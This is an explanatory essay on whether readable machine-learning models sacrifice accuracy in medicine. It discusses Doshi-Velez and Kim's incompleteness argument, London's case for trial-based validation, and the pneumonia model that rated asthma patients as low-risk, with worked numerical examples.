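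The hospital could avoid those three extra misses by lowering the readable model's threshold and accepting more false alarms. If the scores of sick and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, the readable model has 90% sensitivity at 87% specificity and wrongly flags 1,287 healthy people. The hospital therefore has to choose between three extra missed cases and about 300 extra follow-up examinations. Under the same assumption, the two models' AUCs are 0.965 and 0.956, a difference that looks negligible in a table of results.

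The difference is larger for Mirai and AsymMirai. If we assume bell curves again and set both thresholds to flag 10% of the women who stay healthy, their five-year AUCs imply that Mirai would flag about 31 of every 100 women who go on to develop cancer, and AsymMirai about 24.

Three missed cases in 10,000 are a strong reason to prefer the unreadable model if the disease is deadly, early treatment works, nobody will examine these people again soon, and the gap has been confirmed in the hospital's own patients. Readability would then have to prevent at least three equally serious errors per 10,000 people to compensate. The gap matters less if the next round of screening would find most of the missed cases in time, or if doctors check each result and are better at checking when they can follow the model.

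Small test sets can also produce such a gap by chance. If a test includes only 100 sick people, the two models might disagree about seven of them, with the unreadable model right about five and the readable one right about two. The unreadable model would then detect three more cases, but seven tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. A hospital would need several times as many cases to establish a three-point difference in sensitivity.

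### Disagreement about what counts as interpretable

Researchers don't agree on which models to count as interpretable. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that many definitions of interpretability have a "know it when you see it" quality that makes them hard to quantify. Billa and colleagues include a method that predicts from the most similar past cases, because its procedure is easy to understand. They limit ordinary decision trees to six levels of questions, since deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of branching points. They compare interpretability only between models of the same type, by counting weights or branching points. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider and Thomas use three counts that apply across types: how many features a model uses, how many of them interact, and how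 many have an effect that changes direction as the feature increases.

By counts like these, an EBM with 50 curves and a set of pair terms is much less interpretable than a scorecard with five entries, although most benchmarks put both in the same category. The EBM's results on TabArena therefore show how much accuracy is lost when "interpretable" is defined broadly, and one-page scorecards might do worse.

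Some researchers instead ask people how understandable they find models or their features. In a user study of five common algorithms on four datasets, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* found that users perceived a much less gradual trade-off between accuracy and explainability than the usual charts suggest. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) had volunteers rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers. They then kept the five features that people understood best out of the ten most useful. They report that accuracy remained high, but their volunteers weren't necessarily the people who would use such a model.

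In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) separate two questions that such ratings can conflate: whether a person can follow a model's structure, and whether its parts correspond to anything known in the field. A doctor might be able to read every curve in a model without knowing why one of them dips at age 60. Different programs for fitting additive models can also produce different curves, and *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) gives examples where those curves lead to different insights. If two such models are equally accurate, their test scores are no reason to believe one set of curves over the other.

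### Faults that both models share

All these comparisons score both models against the same recorded outcomes. In the screening example, suppose another 20 of the 10,000 people had the disease, but the records list them as healthy because they never had the test that would have confirmed it. Suppose also that the readable model flags 15 of them and the unreadable model flags none.

| | Unreadable model | Readable model |
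| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded cases found | 90 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Unrecorded cases found | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 90% | 87% |
| True sensitivity | 75% | 85% |

Scored against the records, the readable model is three points behind the unreadable one, but it is really ten points ahead, and the 15 extra cases it found are counted as false alarms. If the unreadable model had found those 15 cases instead, its measured lead would be too small. The test score is the same in both situations, so the hospital cannot use it to tell which one it is in.

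Missing records affected the mammography comparison too. Donnelly and colleagues could count a woman as free of cancer at five years only if she had a clear screening at least five years later. Of the 16,314 patients in the one-year comparison, 5,419 had enough follow-up for the five-year one. The five-year AUCs therefore leave out most of the women, and those who kept returning for screening may differ from those who didn't.

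A fault in the training data can raise both scores. If a hospital's asthma patients survived pneumonia because they received intensive care, the held-back patients with asthma received it too, so a model that rates them low-risk scores higher. Testing under changed conditions catches some other kinds of fault. Billa and colleagues also tested their models on ranges of outcomes left out of the training data, and the EBM stayed among the best. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that Cheng and colleagues use alongside TabArena, includes tests on later periods and on separate groups. But if every hospital gives asthma patients intensive care, records from another year or another hospital will contain the same pattern. Finding the fault then requires knowledge from outside the records, such as a doctor's knowledge of how the hospital treats asthma.

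## The argument that explanations reveal an incomplete problem

A doctor who knows how her hospital treats asthma can correct a risk model's mistake about asthma only if she finds out about it. Defenders of explanation requirements think that explanations are how people like her discover such mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the best-known version of this argument in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, where they trace the need for interpretability to "an incompleteness in the problem formalization". They define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person in understandable terms, so their argument covers both readable models and post hoc explanations.

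Developers usually want more from a system than a high score. They may also want it to be safe, or not to discriminate. If they could list every test that a car must pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory, they could check for safety or discrimination directly. Because they can't write complete lists, they check whether the system's reasoning looks sound.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

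Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for that. Small datasets and poor sensors cause the same kind of uncertainty, which they call quantified variance. An incomplete formalisation instead produces an unquantified bias, which skews the results in some direction by an unknown amount.

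For example, suppose 100 patients have had an operation and the records show that 10 died. The estimated death rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. With 10,000 patients and 1,000 recorded deaths, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points. Now suppose the records miss one death in five because some patients die at home. The true rate is then 12.5%, which is within the range from the small sample (4% to 16%) but outside the range from the large one (9.4% to 10.6%). The extra data have made the hospital more confident in a wrong figure. If somebody counted the missing deaths, the hospital could correct for them, and the problem would no longer be incomplete.

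Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a formalisation is incomplete:

- **Scientific understanding.** A scientist who wants knowledge cannot fully define it in advance, so she asks for explanations that she can turn into knowledge.
- **Safety.** The designers of a complex system cannot list every situation in which it might fail.
- **Ethics.** A lender may want a fair program but have too abstract an idea of fairness to encode, and may also overlook a bias that nobody thought of.
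- **Mismatched objectives.** A system may optimise a proxy for the real goal, such as lower cholesterol regardless of whether patients will keep taking the drug.
- **Competing objectives.** Privacy and prediction quality may each have a precise definition, but people may not know how much of one they must give up for the other.

Explanations serve different purposes in these situations. The scientist wants the explanation for its own sake. When two known aims compete, someone has to choose between them, but nobody has necessarily made a mistake. The claim that explanations improve decisions by exposing mistakes therefore rests mainly on the cases involving safety, ethics and mismatched objectives.

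Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept that a system needs no explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it isn't perfect. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The strongest opponents of explanation requirements think that medical software can qualify for the exemption for well-validated systems.

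### Six steps from an omission to a better decision

Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the effects of gaps in a problem's specification visible. Concluding from this that explanations improve decisions takes six more steps.

| Step | Type of claim |
| --- | --- |
| The stated objective omits something that matters. | Empirical for any particular model |
| Testing against the stated objective cannot show the omission. | Conceptual |
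| An explanation can show it. | Conceptual as a possibility, empirical for a particular explanation |
| Someone recognises the omission. | Empirical |
| Someone repairs it. | Empirical |
| Decisions improve. | Empirical |

The screening example illustrates the claim about testing, since unrecorded cases don't affect the score. But this applies only to tests against the stated objective. A trial that measures another outcome, such as how many patients survive five years, might well show what the objective leaves out.

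Explanations can do better than a test score because they show which inputs influenced the output and how. If a model relies on something it should ignore, a faithful explanation can list it. A missing factor is harder to spot because the explanation lists what the model used, and the reader has to think of what was left out. In such cases, a plain description of the target and the data might reveal as much as any explanation of how the model works.

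Experiments are needed to find out whether people recognise such faults. Repairing one then takes someone with the authority to change the model, the necessary data and a correct idea of what is wrong. Suppose that an omission exists and that four steps must follow: the explanation shows it, someone recognises it, someone repairs it, and the repair improves decisions. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, all four succeed only 41% of the time. Explanations might still be worthwhile at that rate, especially if the omission is dangerous, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that they lead to better decisions.

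The argument also favours some explanation requirements over others. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people looking for bias may need to know what patterns a model uses in general, whereas someone who wants one decision justified needs the reasons for that decision. An expert who reviews the whole model before the hospital uses it is well placed to find an omission. A patient who receives an explanation of her own result, as European law envisages, usually isn't well placed to do so, and she can't repair the model either. She may have other good reasons to want the explanation, but this argument does little to support her claim to one.

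### A drug that patients stop taking

Doshi-Velez and Kim mention the example of cholesterol control in half a sentence and give no figures, so the numbers below are invented. Two drugs lower cholesterol, but the stronger one is unpleasant to take, so more patients stop taking it. Patients who stop get no benefit.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in cholesterol for patients who take it | 50% | 35% |
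| Patients who keep taking it | 40% | 80% |
| Average fall among all patients prescribed it | 20% | 28% |

A system will recommend drug A if its stated objective is to maximize the fall in cholesterol among patients who take the drug. But the hospital should prescribe B if it wants the largest average fall among everyone it treats.

An omission doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. If 60% of patients kept taking each drug, the averages would be 30% for A and 21% for B, and the system would be right to recommend A even though it doesn't account for adherence. With B's original figures, A is the better choice whenever more than 56% of patients keep taking it.

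The hospital could do better than switching everyone to B by starting everyone on A and moving those who stop to B. Suppose that every patient who can tolerate A would also keep taking B. Of every 100 patients, 40 would then stay on A, 40 would settle on B and 20 would take neither, for an average fall of 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 35% = 34%. The original recommendation was right for the 40 who stay on A, and a reviewer who simply replaced A with B would make them worse off. The average fall is still only a proxy, because the hospital presumably wants to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

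An explanation of the system's advice might list the patient's cholesterol, age and other medicines. A doctor whose patients keep stopping drug A might notice that the list includes nothing about whether patients keep taking the drug. But a trial that followed everyone prescribed each drug would show the difference between 20% and 28% without any explanation. The example shows how a stated objective can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that people need explanations to discover the problem.

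### How both sides can be right

Let U be the stated objective and V the intended one, with higher scores better on both. Let h be the available model with the highest U, and r the model that results from a repair. Then U(r) cannot exceed U(h), but V(r) can exceed V(h), because nobody chose h for its score on V. In the cholesterol example, h recommends A and r recommends B, so U falls from 50 to 35 and V rises from 20 to 28.

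The gap between the two objectives determines whether the repair is worthwhile. Write g for U − V, which is 30 for A and 7 for B. Then

V(r) − V(h) = [U(r) − U(h)] + [g(h) − g(r)]

or, with the numbers filled in, 8 = −15 + 23. The repair loses 15 points on the stated objective but closes the gap by 23. If the gap were the same for every model, a repair could never gain anything. If it varied by at most 2 points between models, no repair could gain more than 2 points on V. How much defenders can hope to gain therefore depends on how unevenly the omission affects the available models.

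The inequality for U also has limits. A repair can raise both scores if developers hadn't already found the best possible model, or if it adds a new kind of data that makes new models possible. If the repair corrects the recorded outcomes, it changes U itself, so the old and new scores are no longer comparable. The inequality is therefore consistent with the better accuracy that Rudin's team reported after correcting its data on New York's electrical grid.

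Critics are therefore right that a repair can't improve on the best possible score for the stated objective and often lowers the score. If U and V are nearly the same, that loss is real. Defenders are right that a lower U doesn't establish a lower V, but it doesn't establish a higher V either. A third drug that lowered cholesterol by 30% and that half the patients kept taking would score 30 on U and 15 on V, worse than A on both. A model could likewise be readable and still score worse on both, so readability alone doesn't show that a model gains on V as B does.

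Defenders also have to show that a repair improved V, which requires measuring V or something close to it. If that's possible, the hospital could have tested the original model on V and perhaps found the fault without an explanation. The best reply is that people often don't know what V includes until something strikes them as wrong. For example, they don't measure adherence until they realize it matters. On this view, people can use an explanation to work out what to measure, but they still have to confirm the suspected fault by measuring it.

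### The case for testing instead

Alex John London, the ethicist who argues for putting accuracy first in medicine, thinks doctors seldom have the knowledge that explanations are supposed to draw on. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand the forces on it fairly completely. Doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain how it works. Their judgements about individual patients can be just as hard to understand, even for other doctors.

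London's other examples are plausible explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Researchers also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

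To recognise an omission, a doctor compares the model's reasoning with what she believes about the disease. If her belief is wrong, she may "repair" a model that was right. If a readable model had shown, when radical mastectomy was standard, that smaller operations worked as well, many surgeons would probably have blamed the data.

London argues that regulators should treat models much like drugs and approve each one for particular uses. Developers would state the exact task, test the model on data from varied settings, find where it fails and compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards. He thinks the asthma case is a reason to limit models to tested uses, not a reason to make them readable. He also worries that readable models encourage misuse, because people who can see an association may mistake it for a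 cause.

His position is closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's than it looks, since they exempt well-validated systems from needing explanations and he describes how a system could qualify. He disagrees with them about how often validation can be thorough enough. A trial that counts deaths can correct a false theory about deaths, but it can't detect a harm that nobody thought to measure.

### Trust in reliable processes

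Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a related view called computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor has good reason to believe a model's result if it came from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They describe four signs of reliability: developers have checked the system against known solutions and experimental data, its results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model, similar systems have a good track record, and experts endorse it. A doctor could then trust the chemotherapy dose recommended by an unreadable program without knowing how the program arrived at it.

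Proponents of this argument also object to post hoc explanations, in which a second program explains the first. They see no reason to believe the second program's account. If that program is opaque too, explaining it would take a third, and so on. A readable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second program. In reply, a regulator can test a post hoc explanation, as the Berkman Klein group proposed, by checking whether it predicts what the model does when the inputs change slightly. But the regulator would then be trusting the explanation because it passed a test, and reliabilists recommend trusting the model itself on the same basis.

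Durán and Jongsma's claim covers only whether to believe a program's prediction, which doesn't settle what to do. For example, a reliable program may predict that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors must deliberate and discuss the options with patients, which requires them to be able to explain the treatments rather than the algorithm.

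A record of reliability is a better reason to trust a prediction than a recommendation. If a program recommends a particular course of chemotherapy, it may have built in a judgement about how much pain is worth how many extra months of life. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the patient and doctor then have little way of knowing what that judgement was. The problem as specified leaves out the patient's own preferences, which a record of reliability cannot supply.

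Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds computational reliabilism promising but too vague, because it does not specify how accurate a model must be to count as reliable. A model might qualify just by being slightly better than a poor predecessor. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents a more recent version of the theory, in which a process is reliable for a task if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it for that task. This definition stops developers from relying on a model's record on a different task, but "usually" still sets no threshold.

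Reliability is also an average over many patients, but a doctor has to decide about one. If she and the model disagree, reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the theory can't currently resolve such disagreements. Suppose that for a yes/no diagnosis the model is right about 90 patients in 100, the doctor is right about 85, and both are right about 80. They disagree about 15 patients, and the model is right about 10 of these and the doctor about 5. If she always defers, 90 patients get the correct diagnosis. If an explanation helped her identify the 5 patients she gets right and the model gets wrong, 95 would. If it made her overrule the model every time they disagreed, only 85 would.

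### Where models differ from drugs

Véliz and colleagues identify a weakness in the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become outdated. They imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is and has learned that people near a toxic factory tend to have dangerous tumours. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may overestimate the danger for patients in that postcode, and some may have operations they don't need.

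A patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success in the records. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment, not the signs of reliability that Durán and Jongsma list. This objection applies to Durán and Jongsma's theory but not to London's, since he asks for trials. The example can also support the case for requiring explanations. A readable model would show how much weight it gave the postcode, and a local doctor who knew that the factory had closed could warn of the problem without waiting for a trial. She would still need some evidence that the risk had also fallen.

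Grote objects that trial results carry over less well for models than for drugs. A drug that works in a representative trial will often work elsewhere, but a model may fail at another hospital in the same city if the patients, cameras or record-keeping differ. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many eye photographs that a model could not grade, although it had outperformed specialists during development. This is a good reason to test models where people will use them, but less clearly a reason to make them readable, since staff could tell that the photographs were ungradable without knowing how the model worked.

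Grote nevertheless prefers interpretable models, but not just for their simplicity. He notes that philosophers and scientists tend to like simple theories, but that this preference needs a justification in medicine. He doubts that regression models or decision trees can match the best neural networks on many clinical tasks, so he favours networks with some readable parts. One such network judges breast lesions by comparing them with typical examples. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some of the training images, and the researchers penalised the network for relying on anything else, which in effect made part of the intended objective count towards the score. The network's AUC was about 7 points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that nobody has established how it compares with an unrestricted network, or whether it reduces diagnostic errors.

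He accepts that new results could refute his case against the trade-off. Even if interpretable models turn out to be less accurate, he would still choose a stable model that people understand reasonably well over one that is usually excellent but can go badly wrong. He acknowledges that this preference may be a value judgement. His argument also depends on the interpretable model being more stable, which a hospital would have to test.

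### When evidence, guarantees or explanations suit

The Berkman Klein report treats explanation as one of three ways to hold AI systems accountable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues match each of them to a type of problem:

| Tool | Suits | Does not suit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical guarantee | Problems where people can fully formalise both the problem and the solution | Most real problems, which people cannot formalise well enough |
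| Statistical evidence | Outcomes that people can fully formalise, where responsibility doesn't depend on how the decision came about; problems where people can wait for some bad outcomes and measure them | Objectives that people cannot fully formalise in advance |
| Explanation | Incompletely specified problems with unclear objectives and possibly wrong inputs | Situations where no other form of accountability is possible |

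People trust some systems, such as encryption, because of a mathematical proof. The last entry in the table looks like a mistake, because the working group also writes that explanation might be the only tool available for some problems that are hard to formalise.

A hospital's risk model fits partly into more than one row. The hospital can count deaths within 30 days and check statistically whether they fall, but it may have no agreed measure of lasting damage or of fair access to beds. Some patients also come to harm while the hospital waits for enough bad outcomes to measure. For most such models, trials and explanations seem to complement each other, because a trial covers what the hospital can define and an explanation helps people look for what the hospital left out.

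According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society generally demands an explanation from a person only if the decision affected someone else, if there is some value in knowing whether it was mistaken, and if there is reason to suspect a mistake. The last condition is hard to reconcile with the argument from incompleteness, since an omission that tests can't detect may never make anyone suspicious. Doshi-Velez and colleagues do count inadequate inputs, such as a lender's failure to check a credit report, as grounds for suspicion. The cholesterol system's lack of data on adherence would qualify, but only for someone who had been told about it.

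### Trade-offs between models and conflicts between values

Fazelpour warns that a trade-off between two measured properties of a model need not reflect a conflict between the values behind them. Even if the most accurate model in a comparison is unreadable, a hospital may not have to choose between accurate decisions and understandable ones.

One reason is that institutions often care about something hard to define, such as severe health needs, but train models on something easier to measure. Fazelpour suggests that an apparent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability should lead us to check whether the measured outcome was a good choice. The measure of interpretability may be just as poor. He cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions after seeing that they came from a simple decision tree, even though its simplicity was meant to increase their trust.

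Another reason is that doctors and models make decisions together. In an invented example, a model is correct for 48 of 50 younger patients and 30 of 50 older ones, or 78% overall. The doctors have learned to follow it for younger patients and to use their own judgement for older ones, which is correct for 42 of 50. Together they make 90 correct decisions in 100. An update then makes the model correct for 42 patients in each group, or 84% overall. If the doctors keep their old habits, they now make only 84 correct decisions, 6 fewer than before, even though the model is more accurate. V therefore depends on the people who use a model as well as on the model, so the same software can have a different V in two hospitals.

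This is why Fazelpour argues against London that a less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions. The objection shows that London's conclusion doesn't follow from accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that interpretable models usually lead to better decisions. A trial comparing doctors who use the interpretable model with doctors who use the more accurate one could settle the matter for a particular hospital, and London recommends this kind of test.

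Completing the objective can create new conflicts. Fazelpour observes that organisations sometimes leave a term such as "good applicant" vague on purpose, so that people who disagree about its meaning can still work together and use discretion in individual cases. Once developers replace the term with a precise target, those people have to settle their disagreement or accept a definition that some of them reject.

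## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk

Defenders and critics of explanation requirements cite the same case. In the mid-1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Hospital treatment cost roughly 20 times as much as home treatment, and hospitals can be dangerous for people who don't need to be there. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened in the project, which Rich Caruana had worked on.

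### The rule about asthma

The researchers tried several kinds of model on two sets of records, and neural networks ranked the patients by risk most accurately. The networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on the other. The researchers also tested a rule learner, a program that searches past cases for if-then rules. It predicted less accurately than the networks, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

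The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. This is an example of confounding by treatment, in which recorded outcomes reflect the care patients received, so a group that doctors treat aggressively can look low-risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

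The researchers never saw the rule inside a network, but they assumed that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the more accurate networks had too. They knew how they might correct a network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, and a network might have learned to send them home. The team therefore kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial and went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

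Caruana and colleagues published this account about twenty years after the events. Two 1990s papers by project members, discussed below, don't mention the asthma rule, so the account of how the team reached its decision relies largely on participants' memories. The pattern is better documented, because it appeared again when Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data.

### What the researchers gave up

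An AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86 looks like a large loss of performance in exchange for readability. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the best network had an AUC of 0.863 and logistic regression had 0.774. These models predicted "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death.

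Much of the gap seems to be due to that particular logistic regression. It scored 0.829 after training on 800 patients, but only 0.774 after training on all 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suggest that their way of selecting variables may have caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.851 with 35 rules, and its difference from the network was small enough to be due to chance. So on this dataset, the researchers had a model that people could read and that scored only about 0.01 below the best network.

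The other dataset was larger, with 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on it, using a measure closer to the hospital's decision than the AUC. They had each model pick out the patients most likely to survive, and counted how many of those patients died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other whether they picked out 10% of all patients or 60%, and no model differed reliably from logistic regression.

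A difference of less than one percentage point could still matter here, because the project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients a model rated low-risk, according to *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). But Cooper and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 27,000 patients, and in some cases more than two million, to confirm differences as small as the ones they saw.

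### Reading and editing the model

Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger dataset in 2015. It has 46 features per patient, and 10.86% of the patients died. They trained five kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | Readable? | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest | no | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, an older boosting method | no | 0.849 |
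| GAM | yes | 0.854 |
| GA2M | yes | 0.858 |

The two additive models had the highest AUCs, though the differences were small. With about 450 deaths in the test set, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.02. Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from fitting curves to age and the other continuous measurements. Medical experts had divided these measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and the GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same ranges. The comparison leaves out the original networks, but if their AUC was 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, the GA2M roughly matched them.

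The GA2M has 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs of features. Graphs show how many points each single-feature term contributes at each value of the feature, and coloured grids show the pair terms. Age, for example, contributes about −0.27 points for patients under 50 and +0.35 at 86. The model adds a patient's points to a baseline to get a total score s, then converts s into a risk of death with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). Each additional point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

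The graph for asthma has only two values, and the value for patients with asthma is below zero. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can see that something is wrong. She can set the term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma adds points, without changing the other terms.

The patient in the next table is invented, and so are the points. The hospital admits anyone with a risk of at least 10%.

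| | Original model | Asthma term removed | Asthma term reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age 82 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| No cancer | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Normal kidney test | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Asthma | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Total score | −2.6 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Risk of death | 6.9% | 10% | 14.2% |
| Decision | home | borderline | hospital |

With a threshold of 10%, reversing the term changes the decision for every asthma patient whose other terms put the risk between 6.9% and 14.2%. The 10% figure keeps the arithmetic simple, but the pneumonia specialist who advised on the 2005 study thought thresholds between 1% and 5% were relevant. The choice between removing the term and reversing it also matters, and the correct choice can't be determined from the data. An expert has to supply the +0.4, and if she sets it too high, the hospital will admit people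 who would have been safer at home.

Caruana and colleagues found two more suspicious terms that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect these patients may also receive earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating further before anyone edits the terms.

If patients with chest pain die less often because they receive more aggressive treatment, the hospital should not use their low death rate as a reason to send them home. But if the pain makes people see a doctor sooner, they may be less ill when they arrive, and the original term may be right. The graph looks the same in both cases. What the feature records also matters, because the 1997 study appears to list it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that could well be a symptom of the pneumonia itself.

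The graphs also showed that the model gave the same risk for every heart rate between 40 and 120. The researchers found that this was because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever compiled the database had entered a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or missing.

### Why the original test set cannot reward the repair

Asthma patients in the test set usually went to intensive care too, so a model that moves them up the ranking looks worse.

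Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without, alike in every other respect. The original model gives all the asthma patients a lower risk score than the others, and the repaired model gives them a higher one. The first row of the table shows what the hospital recorded, and the second shows what would have happened if it had sent everyone home.

| | Deaths with asthma | Deaths without asthma | AUC, original | AUC, repaired |
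| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual care | 60 | 110 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Everyone at home | 250 | 150 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The repaired model better identifies who needs a hospital bed, but the hospital has records only for the first row, and on those it scores worse than guessing. In a real test set, its AUC would drop far less, since few patients have asthma and the models use many other features. Developers who chose models by AUC would still reject the repair.

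The second row also can't be obtained from any ethical experiment. Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that the ideal database would come from a trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random, but that such a trial would leave some severely ill people without the care they needed. They proposed instead to choose at random which doctors would see the model's predictions, then compare how the two groups' patients fared. Such a trial could show the benefit of repairing the model, because it would measure the results of decisions. The 2005 study cites a similar trial, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. That trial doesn't show whether a neural network would have done as well.

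### London's reply

London, who argues for testing models like drugs, thinks that people draw the wrong lesson from this story. On his reading, the model correctly predicted that asthma patients were at low risk of dying under standard care. A hospital could have used the model's predictions to find groups of patients who do badly with the usual treatment and might need more. The error, he thinks, was using the predictions to decide who should be treated at all.

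He adds that every patient's outcome, not just that of asthma patients, depends on care that the records leave out. With more data on treatment, he argues, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous for patients who don't go to intensive care. He concludes that developers should first work out which decisions a dataset can support.

London is right about what the model predicted, and members of the project had said much the same in the 1990s. Ambrosino and colleagues noted that because their data covered only hospital patients, any model trained on that data had learned to predict "low risk for inpatient mortality". The 1997 study stated the assumption needed to apply such predictions to home treatment, which was that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The researchers made that assumption because they had no data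 on patients treated at home, and said that the models would eventually have to be tested as aids to real decisions.

So the team knew, without needing an explanation, that the data and the decision were mismatched. They carried on because the assumption seemed reasonable for patients at very low risk. The asthma rule showed them a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was false. That is more useful than a general warning because a doctor can check it against what she knows and act on it.

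She might have named asthma without any model if someone had asked her which pneumonia patients she treats differently. That question would have been easy to ask, which supports London's view that understanding the data matters more than understanding the model. But the project included doctors from the start, and the team still missed the possible problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain. A set of graphs leads reviewers to ask such questions about every feature, including those that nobody would otherwise have thought to ask about.

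London's claim about better treatment data also holds only if similar patients received different treatments. Suppose a hospital sends 950 of 1,000 asthma patients to intensive care, where 57 (6%) die, and treats the 50 mildest cases on an ordinary ward, where one (2%) dies. A simple model given data on where each patient was treated would rate asthma patients as safer outside intensive care. To avoid that, the records would also have to show how ill each patient was when the doctors chose the treatment. If every seriously ill asthma patient went to intensive care, even the most detailed records could not show how such patients would have fared without it.

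The 2005 study illustrates the difficulty, because its data did include people treated at home. Of 686 test patients, the network would have recommended home treatment for 394, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome. The doctors had actually sent home 280, of whom five (1.8%) had one. The network seems to have done at least as well while freeing many beds, and Cooper and colleagues estimated that following its recommendations could save about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. However, 132 of the network's 394 patients had been in hospital, and the comparison assumes that they would have done equally well at home. If just three more of them had suffered a dire outcome there, the network's rate would have been 2.0%, higher than the doctors'. Cooper and colleagues state this assumption and call the results preliminary.

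Caruana and colleagues share London's concern that readers will mistake a model's associations for causes. Their graph for age shows a small jump in risk at 67, which might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement, or just an accident of the data. They warn that the graphs describe correlations, and that a term can change if developers add or remove other features. Anyone who edits a term because it looks wrong relies on a belief about causes that they can't confirm from the model.

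### A readable model for inspection only

The hospital might have kept the more accurate network and used a readable model only to look for faults. This is roughly how the project discovered the asthma problem. The researchers saw the pattern in the rule learner's output and concluded that the networks must have learned it too. This arrangement doesn't reduce predictive performance until somebody finds a fault.

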